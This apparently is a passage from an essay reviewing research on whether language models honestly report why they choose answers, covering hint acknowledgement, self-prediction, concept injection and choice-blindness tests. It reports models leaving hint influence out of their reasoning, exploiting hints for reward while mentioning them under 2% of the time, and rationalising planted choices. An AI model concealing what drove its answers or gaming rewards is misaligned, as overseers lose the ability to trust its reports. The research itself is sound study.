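If experimenters supply the cause of a choice, they don't have to infer it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

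Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Share acknowledged |
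|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in 2025. The increase doesn't show that models have become more candid, because Young's hints were more explicit and his standard for an acknowledgement was broader.

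The result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's other method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. By that method, the tested models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. They nearly always mentioned him, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't depend on his opinion. This is a milder failure than that of the stocking shoppers, who never mentioned position.

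Some unacknowledged hints may also have had no effect. Young ran each version of a question once, and a model can change its answer for reasons other than the hint. His sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and the models switched 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also due to chance, and the models acknowledged a hint in none of those, then they acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the remaining 464.

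Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. He infers that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. A simpler explanation is that he asked the models to choose one of four options, and a short answer to that request would not normally list influences. The difference still matters to users, who may see only the answer.

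Training can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can acknowledge a hint without stating how it would have answered otherwise. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models how they would respond if a prompt were altered in a certain way, then altered it and checked. Most of the models did well on the original tasks but struggled to predict their own behaviour. Part of the difficulty may have been imagining the altered prompt and working through it, which takes more than self-knowledge.

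*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. But an edit can succeed without any self-knowledge, since rewriting a glowing film review as a scathing one would change almost any competent model's verdict.

Researchers can separate self-knowledge from general competence by comparing how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in two small models trained to predict the effects of edits.

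Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps somebody else predict it. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and has to guess what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy rises from a₀ to a₁, the score is

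(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. A rise from 75% to 80% would score 20%.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features and came from real data, which avoids the strange combinations that artificial edits can create. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

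Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. When models estimated people's incomes, such failures were more common if education or occupation changed, but not if sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble stating their criteria and aren't trying to hide social bias.

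A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the others were more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. But Morris and colleagues set a stricter test for people, because their observers had seen all of a person's choices, whereas the other models' only information about the first model was that they agreed with it about one case. Freedman and Toni's fitted model is closer to those observers, because it learned from thousands of a language model's choices. When it disagreed with what the language model said, the fitted model was usually more accurate. A model's explanation therefore seems to contain information that an outsider lacks at first, but an outsider can learn much of it by observing the model's choices.

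### A thought planted in the activations

Hints and patient records are text that anyone can read, but in 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could report something that existed only in its activations. His method, concept injection, is a form of steering. An experimenter adds the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations during an unrelated task, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about.

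*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, lists four criteria behind the design. Roughly, the report has to be true (accuracy), depend on the state it describes (grounding), come from inside the model and not from rereading its own output (internality), and involve some recognition of the state as the model's own (metacognitive representation). According to Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 appeared to notice an injection about one time in five. In some other trials, they described imagined sensations such as dust or light.

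*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected the injection in 54% of coherent answers at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. The best rates for Llama 3.1 405B were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported a thought when none had been injected, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

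The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, though they should have been related if the models could partly sense it. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, the models became much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at noticing the injection. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen noticed it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in an answer than wrong ones.

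Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is. Steering a model towards the concept of bread makes it more likely to mention bread, so if it keeps generating text, it may eventually produce the word "bread" and seem to have identified the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people get a vague signal and invent an explanation for it.

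The evidence that models notice injected thoughts is also weaker than it first appeared. At many layers, Qwen was about as likely to report an injected thought when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At one of the settings where it seemed most introspective, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made these claims, so suggestibility doesn't explain the whole effect. Lederman and Mahowald had taken the gap between Qwen's reports about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access, but they lost confidence when a longer question about Qwen itself reduced the reports by a similar amount.

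*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that models also retain the content. The experimenters stopped the steering before asking models to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, so the transcript was the same whichever concept they had injected. Perfect answers would carry 3.2 bits of information about the concept, and the models' answers carried between 0.5 and 1.7. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the steering can persist and make one word more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought, and no result so far settles which explanation is right.

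These experiments show that a model's report about its internal state can be partly correct but include false details. A model that explained its reasons this way would be right that something had influenced it but wrong about what. But nobody in these experiments asked a model to explain a decision, and the injected activations were artificial. A model's ordinary reasons often appear in its prompt or its chain of thought, where it can read them. Trouble naming an injected concept is therefore weak evidence about how often a model is wrong when it says it chose a drug for its safety.

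### Tests that people and models have both taken

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) applied the attribute-weight design to models in *Self-Interpretability*. In the study of homes, Morris had to estimate people's real weights from their choices, but here the researchers set the weights by training a model on choices that followed randomly assigned preferences. They then asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute. They conclude that models can describe complex internal processes that drive their decisions, and that training can improve these descriptions.

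Random weights help rule out imitation. Most people choosing a home prefer a quiet street, so a model could say it does too without knowing anything about itself. If training has taught it to care mainly about ceiling height, it can't get the right answer by repeating what people usually say. Even so, the model may have learned a general fact about itself rather than observed how it made any particular choice. Jan Betley and colleagues similarly found that models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking. People's reports in the study of homes may also reflect general self-knowledge rather than observation of each choice.

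Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave people and models a version of the choice-blindness experiment. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one in each pair. In four of these trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91% of the four switched trials, and many praised details found only in the rejected response. As in earlier experiments, some noticed a switch but kept quiet about it, and 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation.

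Wu then had 15 models compare responses and explain their choices, and replied with a false remark such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear after the false remark.

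The models seem to do far better than the people, but their task was easier because the conversation still contained their choices and reasons, while the people had no record of theirs. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, four became more likely to accept the false claim, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it, but the letter they had chosen was still in the conversation. The test therefore measures whether a model checks the record and corrects the user, more than whether it remembers choosing.

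Models' willingness to change their answer clearly matters. When Wu described the choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave way in 91% of trials. This isn't choice blindness, because the model was told what it had actually chosen. It may be deference or a genuine change of mind.

Editing the model's own record is closer to the original card trick. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the experimenters picked a choice by random sampling and placed it in the conversation history. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of branches, and its explanations matched it too. When the experimenters supplied a choice and a reason, the model gave that reason. A model can evidently report a reason that is in its context, but it will also justify a choice made at random.

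In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model was less likely to change an earlier answer when it could see that answer and took it to be its own. This effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to another model. People similarly tend to hold on to opinions they believe they have expressed, although a model may simply be continuing a conversation in which it has already taken a position.

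### Whether people are the right standard

Because people also invent reasons, some argue that models need only be as accurate as people. David Cox of IBM told Brodsky that the brain tells stories about why it did something, that these aren't always accurate, and that machines may be similar. On this view, it would be odd to reject a model's account for inaccuracies we accept from colleagues and witnesses. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved predictions for every model, so a stricter standard might also lead people to ignore useful information.

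One problem with this argument is that people's accuracy about their own reasons varies between studies. People missed most switched faces, but their reports of how they chose homes had a correlation of 0.80 with their actual weights. Comparing a model with the shoppers in the stocking study therefore sets an easy standard. Freedman and Toni's models also had a different task from the people choosing homes. The models named the top attribute in one choice, while the people rated nine attributes after a hundred choices, so comparing 61% with 0.80 doesn't show which group knows itself better.

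A stronger objection is that models learn from human writing, including people's explanations of what they did, so a model can give the reason a person would give even if something else caused its choice. People also borrow reasons from shared theories of how people choose, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but those theories are at least about people and may not fit a model.

Some models may explain their answers by borrowing the reasons people would give. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the edits that larger models proposed to change their own answers were more likely to work, and also overlapped more with the reasons people gave. Larger models may know themselves better, or they may judge the texts more as people do, so that borrowed human reasons are more often true of them. If so, an outsider would explain their behaviour equally well on ordinary cases,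 and both the outsider and the model would go wrong where the model differs from people. Someone checking an agent most needs an accurate report in those cases.

Researchers can judge an explanation by whether it lets someone predict what the agent would do if the situation were different. This standard is more useful than human accuracy, applies to both people and models, and doesn't require agreement about what introspection is.

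This standard also has limits, since the result depends on which changes the researcher tries. An explanation can improve predictions because it states a common rule, even if the model didn't follow that rule in the case it was explaining. A true explanation can also fail the test if another cause was enough to produce the same choice, as in some of Kimi's disclosures to investors. Good predictions are therefore evidence for an explanation, but they don't prove that the stated reason caused the choice.

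Resampling makes this standard practical for models. If a model chooses drug A in 55 of 100 runs from the same state and drug B in 45, no difference in its prompt or earlier reasoning explains why a particular run went one way. A confident reason for choosing A rather than B in that run would be a rationalisation, although the model could still truthfully say what made the choice close. A researcher can also remove the attribute the model gave as its reason and run it again, or train the model to have certain preferences and check whether it reports them.

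Nobody can rerun a shopper's choice in this way, so researchers often can't check people's reports of their reasons like this. That is a reason to be cautious about people's reports, but researchers should still check models' reports, since the test is available for them.
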